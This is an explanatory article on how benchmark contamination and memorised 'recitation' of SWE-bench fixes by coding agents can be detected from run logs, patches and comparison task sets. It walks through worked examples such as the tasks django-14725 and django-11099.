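# Detecting recitation in agent runs from the agent's actions

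## What recitation is and how an agent's log records it

In AI testing, recitation means producing a task's answer from memory of its published solution instead of deriving it from the materials given. The problem has come up mostly with coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command to a computer, reads the output, and picks the next command, and eventually submits a change to a piece of software. Developers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The best-known coding benchmarks take their tasks from public software projects, so the answers are on the open web, in the same places where AI companies gather training data.

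People use benchmark scores to predict how well an agent will fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A pass that the agent recited from memory is poor evidence of that ability, but automatic scoring still counts it because remembered and derived fixes pass the same tests. Any difference between them would be in how the agent reached the fix. The agent's log records that process in detail, but it may not reveal whether the fix was recited.

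### One task from start to finish

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, *SWE-bench*, 2023). Each task begins with an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer later closed with a change to the code. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

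The task django-14725 comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its number is that of the pull request, the proposed change that the project's maintainers eventually merged. In the short issue behind it, *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Graham pointed out that Django had no way to make an "edit only" page for a group of database records. Users tried to get one by setting the number of extra blank forms to zero, but that setting only controls how many blank forms the page displays. A visitor can still add more with JavaScript, or send extra data by hand, and Django will create new records.

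The agent gets this text and a copy of Django from just before the fix. Finding the file, function or lines that must change (localisation) is a large part of the job. The average SWE-bench codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines outside its tests, and the average human fix changes 33 lines across 1.7 files.

In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute Epoch AI describes how it runs the benchmark, and its set-up is fairly typical. The prompt describes the issue, the repository, the available tools and the budget of tokens (chunks of text a model reads and writes), and it instructs the model not to change the tests. The model takes one action, sees the output, and takes the next. It can run shell commands and view or edit files. Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes the project's version history from after the issue so that the agent cannot look up the human fix during the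 run, which would be runtime retrieval rather than memory.

When the agent stops, the scoring program applies its patch and runs tests that the agent has never seen. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. Others passed both before and after, and check that the patch doesn't break something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes. OpenAI notes that the tests for django-14725 require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for.

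The reference patch, also known as the gold patch, is the human-written code change that fixed the original issue. The scoring never compares the agent's patch with it. *GSoC Task 6* (2019), a blog post about an earlier attempt at the same feature, contains the main idea, which is that if `edit_only` is on, the method that saves the forms saves changes to existing records and skips new ones. A developer named Vlad built on that attempt to finish the feature and, at the reviewers' request, also added the parameter to the functions that create groups of forms.

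SWE-bench stores each task as one database record. According to its dataset guide, the record contains the issue text, the starting version of the code, the names of the hidden tests and the reference patch, which the guide advises anyone trying to solve the problem not to look at. Anyone can download the records. Contamination is the presence of such tasks or solutions in a model's training data. For django-14725, this could happen without the dataset, because the ticket and the blog post both contain parts of the answer.

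### Two runs of the same task

A trajectory is the time-ordered record of an agent's run: messages, files read, searches, edits, commands and their outputs. For example, in Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a specification for such logs, every step has a number, a timestamp and a source (user, agent or system). An agent's step can also include its message, its reasoning, the tool it called with the exact arguments, and the output that came back. Some agent steps in Harbor's examples have no reasoning, so a reader has only the actions to interpret.

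Here are two trajectories for django-14725, both invented. The first belongs to an agent that works the fix out.

1. Search the repository for `FormSet`. The matches include `django/forms/formsets.py` and `django/forms/models.py`.
2. Read `formsets.py`. It builds and checks forms but never writes to the database.
3. Read `models.py` around `save()`. The method saves existing objects, then calls `save_new_objects()`.
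4. Write and run a small script that submits one form too many. A new record appears, as Graham described.
5. Edit `models.py`: add a setting `edit_only`, after the phrase in the issue, and make `save_new_objects()` stop early when the setting is on.
6. Run the script again. No new record. Run Django's existing formset tests. One fails, because a function that creates formsets does not pass the setting along.
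7. Correct that, rerun the tests, submit.

The other agent remembers the fix.

1. Open `django/forms/models.py` at the function `modelformset_factory`.
2. Add `edit_only=False` to the same functions as the reference patch, and the same branch to `save()`.
3. Submit.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into six types: navigate, search, read, probe (run some code to see how it behaves), edit and test. Suppose that a solver's run and a reciter's run both pass. The solver's run includes nearly all six types, while the reciter's has only a read and an edit.

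The comparison shows three signs of recitation. The reciter edits the right file without exploring, meaning that the reference patch also changes that file and nothing earlier in the log, such as a search result or an error message, could have led the agent there. It also submits a near-copy of the reference patch, putting the new branch in `save()` when an early stop in `save_new_objects()` would have worked just as well. Deciding how close a patch must be to count as a near-copy is a separate measurement problem. Finally, the reciter skips tests that a solver without the answer would need. The solver could not know whether its change worked until it ran something, and when it did, it found a mistake.

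These signs don't prove recitation. A Django maintainer who had never seen the ticket might go straight to `models.py` and skip the tests out of confidence. A model that has memorized the fix might still search and run tests as it usually does, and its log would then show no signs of recitation.

Real runs are also less tidy than invented ones. Chen and colleagues describe two runs on another task, django-11999, where Django overwrites a display method that the user has defined. In one run, the agent worked in the original repository. It listed the repository, searched for the pattern of the method's name, opened the right file at the matching lines, and finished in 37 actions. For the other run, the researchers disguised the repository, mainly by renaming its files, classes and methods, without changing how the code behaved. That run took 217 actions and produced the same patch.

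Very different trajectories can therefore lead to the same answer, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to tell from a log whether an agent relied on memory. But the agent in the short run searched and read before it edited, so that run is not a recitation like the invented one. The agent was at least familiar with Django's names and layout, which is knowledge that employers value in programmers.

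### What models recall when someone asks

It is now fairly well established that models have memorized these patches. The best-known evidence is OpenAI's February 2026 audit, in which GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, then had 15 turns to draw out what the target model had memorized. It could change the target's standing instructions, the question, and the prefill, which is opening words that the target has to continue as if it had written them.

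After every turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information the response revealed and graded its contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had the answers and could easily reveal them in its questions, another judge checked the strong cases for leaks. OpenAI's staff then manually reviewed the examples published in the post. OpenAI concluded that all the models tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

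OpenAI printed one example per model, and they are not equally good.

For django-11451, the prompt to GPT-5.2 contained the task ID and a fragment of the issue's title, to the effect that something shouldn't query the database when the username is `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. GPT-5.2 named the file and the login method, and supplied the new condition, which is to return immediately `if username is None or password is None`. The fragment mentions only the username, so the password check must have come from somewhere else, most likely memory.

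GPT-5.2 recalled the distinctive condition but put it in the wrong place, though OpenAI calls this output the exact gold patch. In the real patch, the condition comes after two lines that look for the username under another field name, such as an e-mail address. GPT-5.2 put it before them, where it would reject everyone who logs in through that other field. An agent that pasted in the recalled version might well fail the regression tests.

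In a scored run on this task, the same line would also be almost no evidence of recitation, because Augustin had already suggested the full condition in the issue, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*. An agent that submits that condition may be following his suggestion.

In the example for astropy-13236, a task from the Astropy astronomy library, GPT-5 asked Claude Opus 4.5 to name the file and function containing a certain condition, and to quote the comment above it and the code beneath it word for word. Claude got all of it right, but the reference patch deletes those lines. Claude had recited the old code, which any agent sees when it opens the file, and the prompt had already mentioned that the change was about stopping an automatic conversion. The example is good evidence that Claude has memorized that part of Astropy, but only indirect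 evidence that it knows the fix.

The Gemini case, django-11099, is the strongest. Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break, because `$` at the end of a Python pattern also matches just before a final line break. The prompt to Gemini 3 Flash contained the task ID but no description of the bug. Gemini returned the corrected pattern for both affected classes, at the correct line numbers.

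In the ticket *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse suggested a pattern that starts with `\A` and ends with `\Z`. During review, a developer confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave alike in this setting and went back to `^`, so the merged pattern starts with `^` and ends with `\Z`. Gemini wrote the merged pattern, and its version of the issue text has it too, although Grosse never proposed it. An agent working from the issue would more likely use Grosse's version, so on this task the exact form of a patch is some evidence of whether the agent recited it.

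A model can memorize a fix without training on its SWE-bench record, because popular code gets copied to other places. Django publishes the corrected username pattern in its online source code, and the user heindrickdumdum0217 pasted the corrected login method into a later bug report, *Security concerrn in ModelBackend*.

Chen and colleagues measured how common such recall is, whereas OpenAI's post gives only examples. They had human experts split each issue into pieces, ordered from broad to specific, and show them to the model over several rounds. The model started with the task ID and a few pieces, and had no access to the repository, the patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked the model's output for task-specific content that had not yet appeared in the prompt. For every model they evaluated, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and more than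 18% received the top grade, meaning that the model had produced concrete patch lines or details of the tests.

The larger number is weaker evidence of recitation because it includes the lower grades, which cover the names of affected files or functions and the general logic of the repair. A model that knows Django well could guess some of those from half an issue. The experiment covers only SWE-bench Verified and has no control set (comparable tasks whose solutions the model is unlikely to have seen), so it doesn't measure how often good guesses are mistaken for memory. Concrete patch lines are harder to guess, though a correct guess is still possible for one-line fixes.

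The grades also matter for reading a log. A model that has memorized only which file changed would go straight to that file but still have to work out the repair, so its log would show one of the signs of recitation even though the model hadn't recited the answer.

OpenAI's post recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

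### From stored knowledge to a scored run

Contamination is a property of training data, the ability to recall a patch is a property of a model, and recitation is an event that may or may not happen in a particular run. The probes do not justify inferring recall ability from contamination, or recitation from recall ability.

GPT-5 knew the answers when it questioned other models, had 15 turns to adapt, and asked directly for what they remembered. For django-11451, it proposed a "memory game". In a scored run, the agent's task is to repair the code. Epoch AI's description of its prompt mentions the issue, the repository, the budget and the tools, but no task ID. The agent can also read the actual code, so a model that could recite the patch under questioning may still work out the fix from the code and pass legitimately. OpenAI also excluded reasoning models from its targets, whereas GPT-5.2,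 which raised OpenAI's concern on the benchmark, was writing out its reasoning as it worked.

The reverse inference is no safer. A model that reveals no memorized content in 15 turns could still complete the patch from memory once the surrounding code is in its context, because the code is probably a much better cue than a task number.

To show that an agent used memorized information, one needs a run in which it acts on something that only memory could have supplied. Badly specified tests help identify such runs. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found that 35.5% of them had tests that require particular implementation details. In pylint-4551, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue. An agent that picks any other name fails even if its fix is good, so one that passes either guessed the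 name or already knew it.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and OpenAI describes one of them, django-14725. In its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer, GPT-5.2 wrote that the `edit_only` parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noted that the parameter might not exist yet because the repository was a development version of 4.1, and decided to implement it. OpenAI reads this as knowledge of Django's release notes and says the model correctly placed the parameter in version 4.1, though the model had suggested either 4.1 or 4.2. Still, the agent's copy of Django predated the feature, and nothing in the issue links it to a release.

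The name alone would be weaker evidence. Graham's issue contains the words "edit only", so a solver could arrive at `edit_only` without reciting it, as the invented solver did. But other names were plausible. Rav (2016), in a mailing-list thread with the same title as the ticket, proposed `can_create`. After the merge, the developer Matthias Kestenholz commented on the ticket that `can_add` might have been better, because other Django parameters begin with `can_`. An agent that followed the codebase's naming could easily have chosen a similar name and failed.

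This is about the clearest evidence in the audit that a model used memory in a scored run, and it is only partial. GPT-5.2 visibly recalled a name and a rough release number. By the definition of recitation, it recited the part of the answer that the hidden tests required and the issue left out. Whether it also recited the code that goes with them or worked it out is unknown.

The evidence of recitation is in the agent's reasoning rather than its actions. OpenAI published four sentences of that reasoning but none of the searches, reads or test runs around them. Without those sentences, the log would show an agent adding a parameter whose name the issue partly suggests.

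## Three views on how to tell recitation from skill

Whether a log like that one counts as evidence of memory depends on what one examines. Some researchers examine the work the agent did (the process view), some the patch it wrote (the product view), and some how often the same behaviour appears on tasks the model is unlikely to have seen (the comparison view). These views are inferred from the methods researchers chose, and many researchers combine them.

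### The process view: missing work

A fix contains information, such as which file to change and what condition to add. If that information could not have come from the earlier part of the log or from general programming knowledge, the agent guessed or remembered it.

Similar reasoning applies to effort. An agent searches a repository because it doesn't know where the fault is, and it runs tests because it doesn't know whether its change works. An agent that remembers the fix doesn't need to do either. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, argues that a memorized answer is available immediately and needs no analysis, and treats output that opens with a patch as a sign of recall. Song criticizes older methods for measuring text overlap or word statistics rather than whether the model is reasoning or recalling.

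Skipped work is weak evidence that an agent is reciting from memory, because agents also skip work for other reasons. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers 143,209 trajectories and reports that agents with nearly equal results can have consistently different workflows, depending on the model, the effort setting and the scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools). In *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), Shu, Chong and colleagues searched 2,500 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified for bad habits such as skipped verification, and found that these habits mainly indicated how hard the tasks were. A capable agent may skip the tests on an easy task because the fix is obvious. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026), which looks for recurring sequences of actions, explicitly treats them as regularities in behaviour and not as direct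 evidence of what happens inside the model.

These objections weaken the argument from effort more than the argument from information. Habit and confidence can explain why an agent ran no tests, but not how it came up with a function name it had never seen.

### The product view: arbitrary details

Some parts of a fix are forced and others are arbitrary. Any working fix for django-14725 must stop the creation of new records, but the wording of a comment, the name of a helper function or the order of two independent checks could easily differ. Skilled agents will agree on the forced parts. If a patch also repeats several arbitrary details that the agent did not find during the run, the only remaining explanations are luck and earlier exposure, and each further match makes luck less plausible. The amount of searching and testing the agent did beforehand is irrelevant, because even fifty searches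 and a full test run would not explain why it wrote the same odd comment as the original developer.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give this reasoning a mathematical form. They ask how a copyright owner could prove that a company trained a model on a particular text. They reject most statistical tests, but accept word-for-word reproduction of a long, unpredictable passage as proof. Suppose the investigator tries |P| prompts, and |U| continuations are plausible and about equally likely. A model that never saw the text would produce the actual passage by luck with probability at most roughly |P|/|U|.

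As an example with invented numbers, a reference patch might contain three arbitrary choices, each with ten equally good options. That makes 1,000 combinations, so an agent that had never seen the patch would match all three choices about once in 1,000 runs, and a match in a single run is strong evidence of exposure. But an investigator who runs each agent once on 500 such tasks should expect, on average, about one chance match for every two unexposed agents.

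In practice the options are rarely equally likely. The model learned its habits from public code, as many developers did, and it has usually just read the surrounding file, so its first choice of name may well match the developer's. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which only 45 differed in syntax from the developer's. Many matches may therefore be convergence, where the model arrives at the same patch independently because the problem leaves few sensible alternatives.

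A similarity score can blur the distinction between the forced and arbitrary parts of a patch. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) flags an agent's patch as memorized when it is close enough to the historical one. Its measure removes comments and replaces literal values, such as the text of an error message, with placeholders, so that a reworded copy still counts as a copy. This also discards some of the best evidence of exposure and gives more weight to structure, which good solvers converge on. The measure is a sensible way to find suspicious patches, but a high score is weaker evidence than an odd comment repeated from the historical patch.

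Even an exact match doesn't identify the document that the model learned from. According to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), models could still complete about 40% of the passages under study after an exact-match filter had removed those passages from the training data, but only about 1% after an approximate filter. The difference suggests that the models had learned most of these passages from near-copies. That could matter a great deal in a copyright case, but it hardly matters for detecting recitation, because a model that learned a published fix from a lightly edited copy is still reciting it.

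### The comparison view: matched tasks

A skilled agent and an agent reciting from memory can produce identical logs, in which case inspecting a single log can't tell them apart. The two agents may still differ in how often they produce such logs.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) argues that a model relying on skill should do about equally well on comparable tasks, while a model relying on memory should do unusually well on tasks that were probably in its training data. The paper accepts that any working fix will share some text with the reference patch, so overlap alone is a noisy sign of recitation. Its experiments therefore compare groups of tasks. For example, they test whether models can name the faulty file from the issue text more often on SWE-bench Verified than on tasks from other projects.

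Suppose an agent edits without searching in 30 of 100 runs on public tasks, and in 20 of 100 runs on a well-matched control set. We would expect 20 such runs from skill alone, so the extra 10 on the public tasks are evidence of memory, but the counts don't show which runs are which. Someone who read only the 30 logs might call all of them recited.

Well-matched controls are hard to find, because tasks created after the model's training, the obvious choice, also differ from older tasks in other ways. Wu and colleagues point out that switching to a newer benchmark also changes the sample of tasks, so a gap in scores does not isolate the effect of memory. Liang and colleagues name the length of issue descriptions as a confounder. The descriptions average 451 tokens in SWE-bench Verified and about 15 in RefactorBench, one of their comparison benchmarks.

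Zhang and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that measuring how often a test raises a false alarm on a particular text would require training the same model many times without that text. A control set only measures false alarms on other texts. They imagine a text that, through accidents of training, would test as familiar in half of those training runs, while every control text tests as unfamiliar. The measured false-positive rate would be zero, although the true rate for that text is one half.

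Better controls are possible. Shen and colleagues move old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects and rewrite the surrounding code so that the historical patch no longer fits. The project and the kind of bug stay the same, but the rewriting may change the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues favour randomization before publication. For example, a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article and later check how a model ranks the true number among the alternatives. If the true number ranks in the top *k* of *N*, the false-positive rate is at most *k/N*.

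A benchmark maker could apply this idea by drawing one name at random from 100 equally good ones for the reference patch, and keeping it out of the issue and the tests. A model that had not seen the patch would rank that name first only 1% of the time. The evidence would be an arbitrary detail, as on the product view, with an error rate acceptable on the comparison view. It is too late to do this for SWE-bench because developers did not choose the names in its reference patches at random.

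### Where the views part

The three views differ most on whether a single run can be conclusive. On the product view, it can if the patch repeats enough arbitrary details. On the process view, it can if the agent uses a fact that it had no way to find. On the comparison view, a single run is only as informative as the control rate permits. Thousands of runs on unpublished tasks would help to settle this. If agents never matched several arbitrary details of a reference patch they could not have seen, one such match on a public task would be nearly conclusive. If such matches happened often, it would be necessary to count them, as the comparison view holds. The same runs would also test the process view by showing how often each agent goes straight to the right file when memory can't help.

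The views also differ on whether a detector needs the reference patch. The product view requires it, or at least some published solution to compare with. The comparison view requires it only if the sign is similarity to the patch. The process view does not require it, which is useful when the agent has remembered a different solution. On the task astropy-7606, Song's model produced almost the same patch in five separate sessions without any analysis, but the patch did not resemble the reference. Song infers that the model had memorized another solution, though the model could also have made the same bad guess five times.

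An experiment could show when detecting recitation requires comparing an agent's patch with the reference fix. Researchers would train one copy of a model on a set of fixes and another copy without them, then give both the same tasks. If the copy trained on the fixes stopped searching and testing, its actions would be enough to detect recitation. If it searched and tested as before but its patches matched the reference fixes more closely, a detector based only on actions would miss the change. Both results might not apply to a large commercial model.

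Finally, the views tend to deliver verdicts about different things, and people easily confuse them. Take django-11099, the username bug:

- A verdict on a model is that Gemini 3 Flash has memorized some SWE-bench solutions.
- A verdict on a task is that Gemini 3 Flash can reproduce the fix for django-11099.
- A verdict on a run is that, on a particular attempt, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash wrote that fix from memory.

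OpenAI's questioning of Gemini supports conclusions about the model and the task, but not about whether a particular run was recited. A recited run, however, does show that the model knew that task's solution, and therefore at least one solution in the benchmark.

The process and product views can judge a single run. The comparison view is better suited to judging a model on a group of tasks, and it gives each run at best a probability of recitation. A verdict on a task must also specify the model. Song argues that contamination depends on the combination of problem, model and time, because Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted code from astropy-13236 while the later Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches for it. The principle is sound, but the example is weak because Opus 4.5 had quoted only the code that the fix deletes.

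Running an agent on the same task several times would show whether to label each task or each run. One label per task is enough if signs of recitation appear in all of the runs or in none, but if they appear in only some, that label will be wrong for the others.

### Whether remembering a fix is cheating

In ordinary programming, recall is not a fault. A developer who recognizes a bug and remembers how another project fixed it saves time, and nobody expects her to work out the fix from scratch. Liang and colleagues themselves say that models "legitimately learn coding patterns" in training. It would be odd to penalize a model for remembering existing Python code when we praise it for knowing the language.

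The reply is that recitation makes the score a worse measurement, even if the agent did nothing wrong. The score should predict performance on new code, which has no published fix to remember. OpenAI compares contamination to giving students the problems and solutions before a test. The students will do better, but their marks will be a worse guide to how they would do on a different test. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that an evaluation on known vulnerabilities may test how well an agent extracts memorized knowledge instead of how well it analyses and patches.

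This reply is stronger against some kinds of remembered knowledge than others. Knowing that `$` also matches before a final line break is useful in any program that checks usernames. Knowing how Django arranges its files is useful for the next Django bug, but not in a bank's private codebase. Knowing the text of the merged fix for django-11099 is useful for almost nothing except that task. Liang and colleagues draw a similar line between memorization of particular tasks and a bias towards the benchmark's projects. Whether familiarity with a project counts as skill depends on what the score is meant to predict, and a team that maintains Django has good reason to count it.

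The objection is strongest where real tasks repeat earlier ones. Someone applying an existing security fix to an older version of a program needs that fix, so an agent that remembers it is useful. But a benchmark for that job could give the agent the fix and test whether the agent can adapt it.

How much recall distorts a score is an empirical question. If agents that gained ten points on SWE-bench Verified gained about as much on freshly written tasks of similar difficulty, memory would be a minor problem. OpenAI claims that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world ability, but its audit does not measure how much of the models' scores depends on memory.

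## Does editing the right file without exploring show memory?

An agent that goes straight to the right file must have known or guessed where to go. This sign of recitation is the easiest to compute because it requires only the log and the list of files in the reference patch. But an agent that knows the project well may also go straight to the file, which makes the sign harder to interpret.

### Computing the sign from a log

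A program first has to find where the agent began changing the source code. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the agent's first request to its file editor to change one of the repository's source files. Scratch files and scripts for reproducing the bug don't count. This definition is easy to apply to thousands of logs, but it misses edits made through the shell, such as with a search-and-replace command. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) instead compares the contents of the Python files before and after every action. This catches shell edits too, but it requires the files as well as the log.

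The program then lists what the agent had seen by that point. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents find relevant code, records the path, line range and content of every piece of code that an agent opens. Scaffolds write their logs in different formats, so comparing agents also requires converting the logs to a common format. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) does this with a separate parser for each of three agents, turning each log into a sequence of thoughts, actions and results.

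Finally, the program checks whether the agent had any clues to the file's location. The issue may contain the file's path or a stack trace, which lists the files and functions that were running when a program crashed. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) treats stack traces as a realistic part of a bug report rather than as leakage. The same rule makes sense here, because an agent that opens a file from the stack trace has followed a clue. Search results, directory listings and error messages are also clues.

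A first edit is a direct hit if it changes a file in the reference patch and that file's name had not appeared in the prompt or the log before the agent opened it. How much the agent explored before the edit is also worth recording, as counts of searches and directory listings, source files read, and lines read.

Here is an invented run on django-14725, the task about "edit only" formsets:

1. Open `django/forms/models.py` at lines 560 to 700.
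2. Write a scratch script that submits one form too many.
3. Run the script. A new record appears.
4. Edit `django/forms/models.py`.
5. Run the script again. No new record.
6. Run Django's formset tests.
7. Submit.

The first source edit is action 4, because the script in action 2 is a scratch file. Before that edit, the agent made no searches, listed no directories, and read 141 lines of one source file. The reference patch changes that file, and its name had not appeared in the issue or any earlier output, so the run is a direct hit.

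The timing of the edit would not have revealed this, because it comes 57% of the way through the run, which is normal. Patel and colleagues examined 500 runs of Qwen3-coder on SWE-bench Verified, 476 of which included a source edit. The median first edit came 60% of the way through, and 80.5% of first edits came in the second half. An agent can spend the first half of a run testing the bug without ever looking for the file.

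Editing the right file without exploring also doesn't establish that the agent remembered the fix. The issue asks for a change to model formsets, so `models.py` in the `forms` folder is a reasonable guess. Two studies have tested how good such guesses are by asking models to name the file without giving them any way to look for it.

### Naming the file from the issue alone

Liang and colleagues tested ten models, six from OpenAI and four from Anthropic, released between May 2024 and May 2025. Each model received the project's name and the issue text, and had to give one file path. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched any file in the reference patch. On SWE-bench Verified, scores ranged from 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for OpenAI's o3. The projects contain about 760 Python files on average, so a random guess would almost never succeed.

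High scores could reflect skill at guessing, so the study repeated the test on 200 tasks from the rest of SWE-bench, 217 newer issues from the same projects, and 245 tasks built from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. The averages below are calculated from the rounded values in the paper's charts.

| Task set | o3, all issues | Ten models, all issues | Ten models, issues that don't give the path |
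|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 50% | 37% |

The abstract gives the best score on other projects as 53%, but the chart shows Claude 4 Opus at 56% and o3 at 55%. The gap between other projects and Verified is about 20 percentage points with either figure.

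In 27% of Verified tasks, the issue itself reveals the path. Liang and colleagues therefore used simple text rules to filter out issues with paths or import statements, and the last column gives the scores for the rest. The gap did not shrink. The rules are imperfect, because an issue that names only a class passes the filter. A model that knows Django can often infer the file from the class, but the same would be true of NumPy.

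Two smaller comparisons are less useful. The models did much worse on 39 tasks from RefactorBench, whose brief instructions contain little information, and on 75 tasks in C#, a different programming language.

The study attributes the gap to memory of particular tasks and memory of the projects in SWE-bench. Its chart supports the first explanation much better than the second. If the models knew SWE-bench's projects unusually well, they should do better on new Django issues than on issues from a project outside the benchmark, such as NumPy, but on average they do equally well. They do worse on new issues than on old ones from the same projects. However, the paper's text gives a range of 50% to 68% for the newer issues, while its chart shows 43% to 59%. If the text is right, familiarity with the projects matters more than the chart suggests.

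Other differences between old and new issues could explain part of the drop. Engineers screened the Verified tasks for clarity, but the models did almost as well on other SWE-bench tasks, so the screening probably accounts for only a few points. Some of the newer fixes may be in files that did not exist when the models were trained. The comparison could also understate the effect of memory, because the models may have memorized some of the fixes for the newer issues and the other projects. Liang and colleagues selected the newer issues by the date of the SWE-bench dataset, not by each model's training cutoff, and they chose the other projects partly because models had probably seen them.

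For anyone reading a log, the most important number in the table is probably the 39%, which is how often the models named the right file on newer issues that don't give the path. If those issues are a fair control, about two-thirds of the correct answers on Verified (39 of every 59) would have been correct without any memory of the task.

### Rewriting the missing functions

Liang and colleagues' second experiment tested whether models could reproduce the repaired code. They took each file that needed fixing, cut out every function the reference patch changes, and gave the model the rest of the file, the issue and the names of the missing functions. The model had to write the functions in one attempt. The score was the share of five-token sequences in its answer that also appear in the real repaired functions.

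Claude 4 Opus scored 34.9% on Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on other projects. The paper's headline comparison, up to 35% against up to 18%, therefore comes from its most extreme model. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 3.6% on Verified and 2.5% on other projects.

A repaired function usually consists mostly of old code, so a model could score well by remembering Django as it was before the fix. To separate memory of the fix from memory of the old code, the study checked whether each answer was closer to the repaired function or to the faulty one. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the repaired version by roughly two to six points, and the OpenAI models' answers usually by less than two. That is weak evidence of a memorized fix, because a model that understood the issue would also write code closer to the repaired version. The newer issues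 provide stronger evidence, because six of the eight models tested came closer to the faulty version there, although they had the same chance to understand the issue.

The study also gave models only the lines before each changed passage in Verified and asked them to continue. Depending on the model, they reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12% to 32% of tasks. The test had no comparison set, and a short, predictable line counts as a match.

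These results are more about the text of a fix than its location, but they are also relevant to direct hits. A model that can reproduce much of a Django function from memory very likely knows which file the function is in. It would then go straight to that file for any bug in the function, including one that nobody has fixed.

### Sixfold, threefold or twofold

In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported much larger gaps. They compared Verified with Python tasks from two other sources. The first was BeetleBox, a collection of bugs in several languages. They took 100 issues from each of five of its projects, including Ansible and LangChain, and replaced any that were too vague to act on. The second was SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks.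 They used its sets for January and September 2025, which should both be new to the models because they put the end of the models' training data at November 2024.

Prathifkumar and colleagues gave the models either the issue alone or the issue and a list of the project's files, but not the files' contents. They counted how often the answer included every file in the reference patch and how often it included at least one. Claude 3.5's results are below, and Claude 3.7's follow the same pattern.

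| Task set | Issues | Issue only: every file | Issue only: at least one | With file list: every file | With file list: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 65% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 500 | 12% | 43% | 21% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, Jan 2025 | 109 | 17% | 35% | 43% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, Sep 2025 | 50 | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |

The paper's sixfold and threefold gaps both refer to naming every file from the issue alone. The sixfold gap is with BeetleBox, where the ratio is 5.3 for both models. The threefold gap is with SWE-rebench, where the ratio is 3.3 to 3.7 for the January set and 5.4 to 7.9 for the small September set.

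Naming every file is harder when a fix changes more files. Prathifkumar and colleagues do not report how many files the fixes in each set change, but the table suggests that the sets differ. When Claude 3.5 found at least one file, it had found all of them in 89% of cases on Verified but only 28% on BeetleBox. Prathifkumar and colleagues take the ability to find every file as the strongest sign of leakage. A simpler explanation is that most fixes in Verified change a single file, so a model that finds one file has usually found them all. Repeating the comparison on single-file fixes alone would show which explanation is right.

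A direct hit requires only one correct file, so the relevant ratio for logs is the one for at least one file, which is about 1.7 for BeetleBox and about 2 for SWE-rebench. This measure may still overstate the models' accuracy on every set, since they could apparently name several files, whereas Liang and colleagues allowed only one.

Given the file list, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 87% of the January 2025 issues, slightly more than the 84% on Verified. So on new issues the model seems to have understood the bug well enough to recognize the right file, and mainly lacked the file's name. Much of the twofold gap may therefore come from familiarity with the older projects' layouts rather than memory of their fixes. On BeetleBox, however, a 15-point gap remained even with the list. The September set has only 50 issues, too few to say whether its 10-point gap is real.

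### From a test of recall to an agent's run

Both studies required a model to answer at once without looking anything up, which agents rarely have to do. An agent can easily search a repository, so it has little reason to rely on a guess, even when the guess would be right. The 76% for o3 is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent using o3 would make a direct hit.

Agents seem to explore even on familiar benchmarks. In the runs that Patel and colleagues studied, shell commands were the most common actions before the first source edit, and file reads made up another 31%. Nobody in these studies tested whether Qwen3-coder could name the files from the issues alone, so it might have searched because it didn't know where to look. But training on long, careful runs might also teach an agent to search whether or not it needs to.

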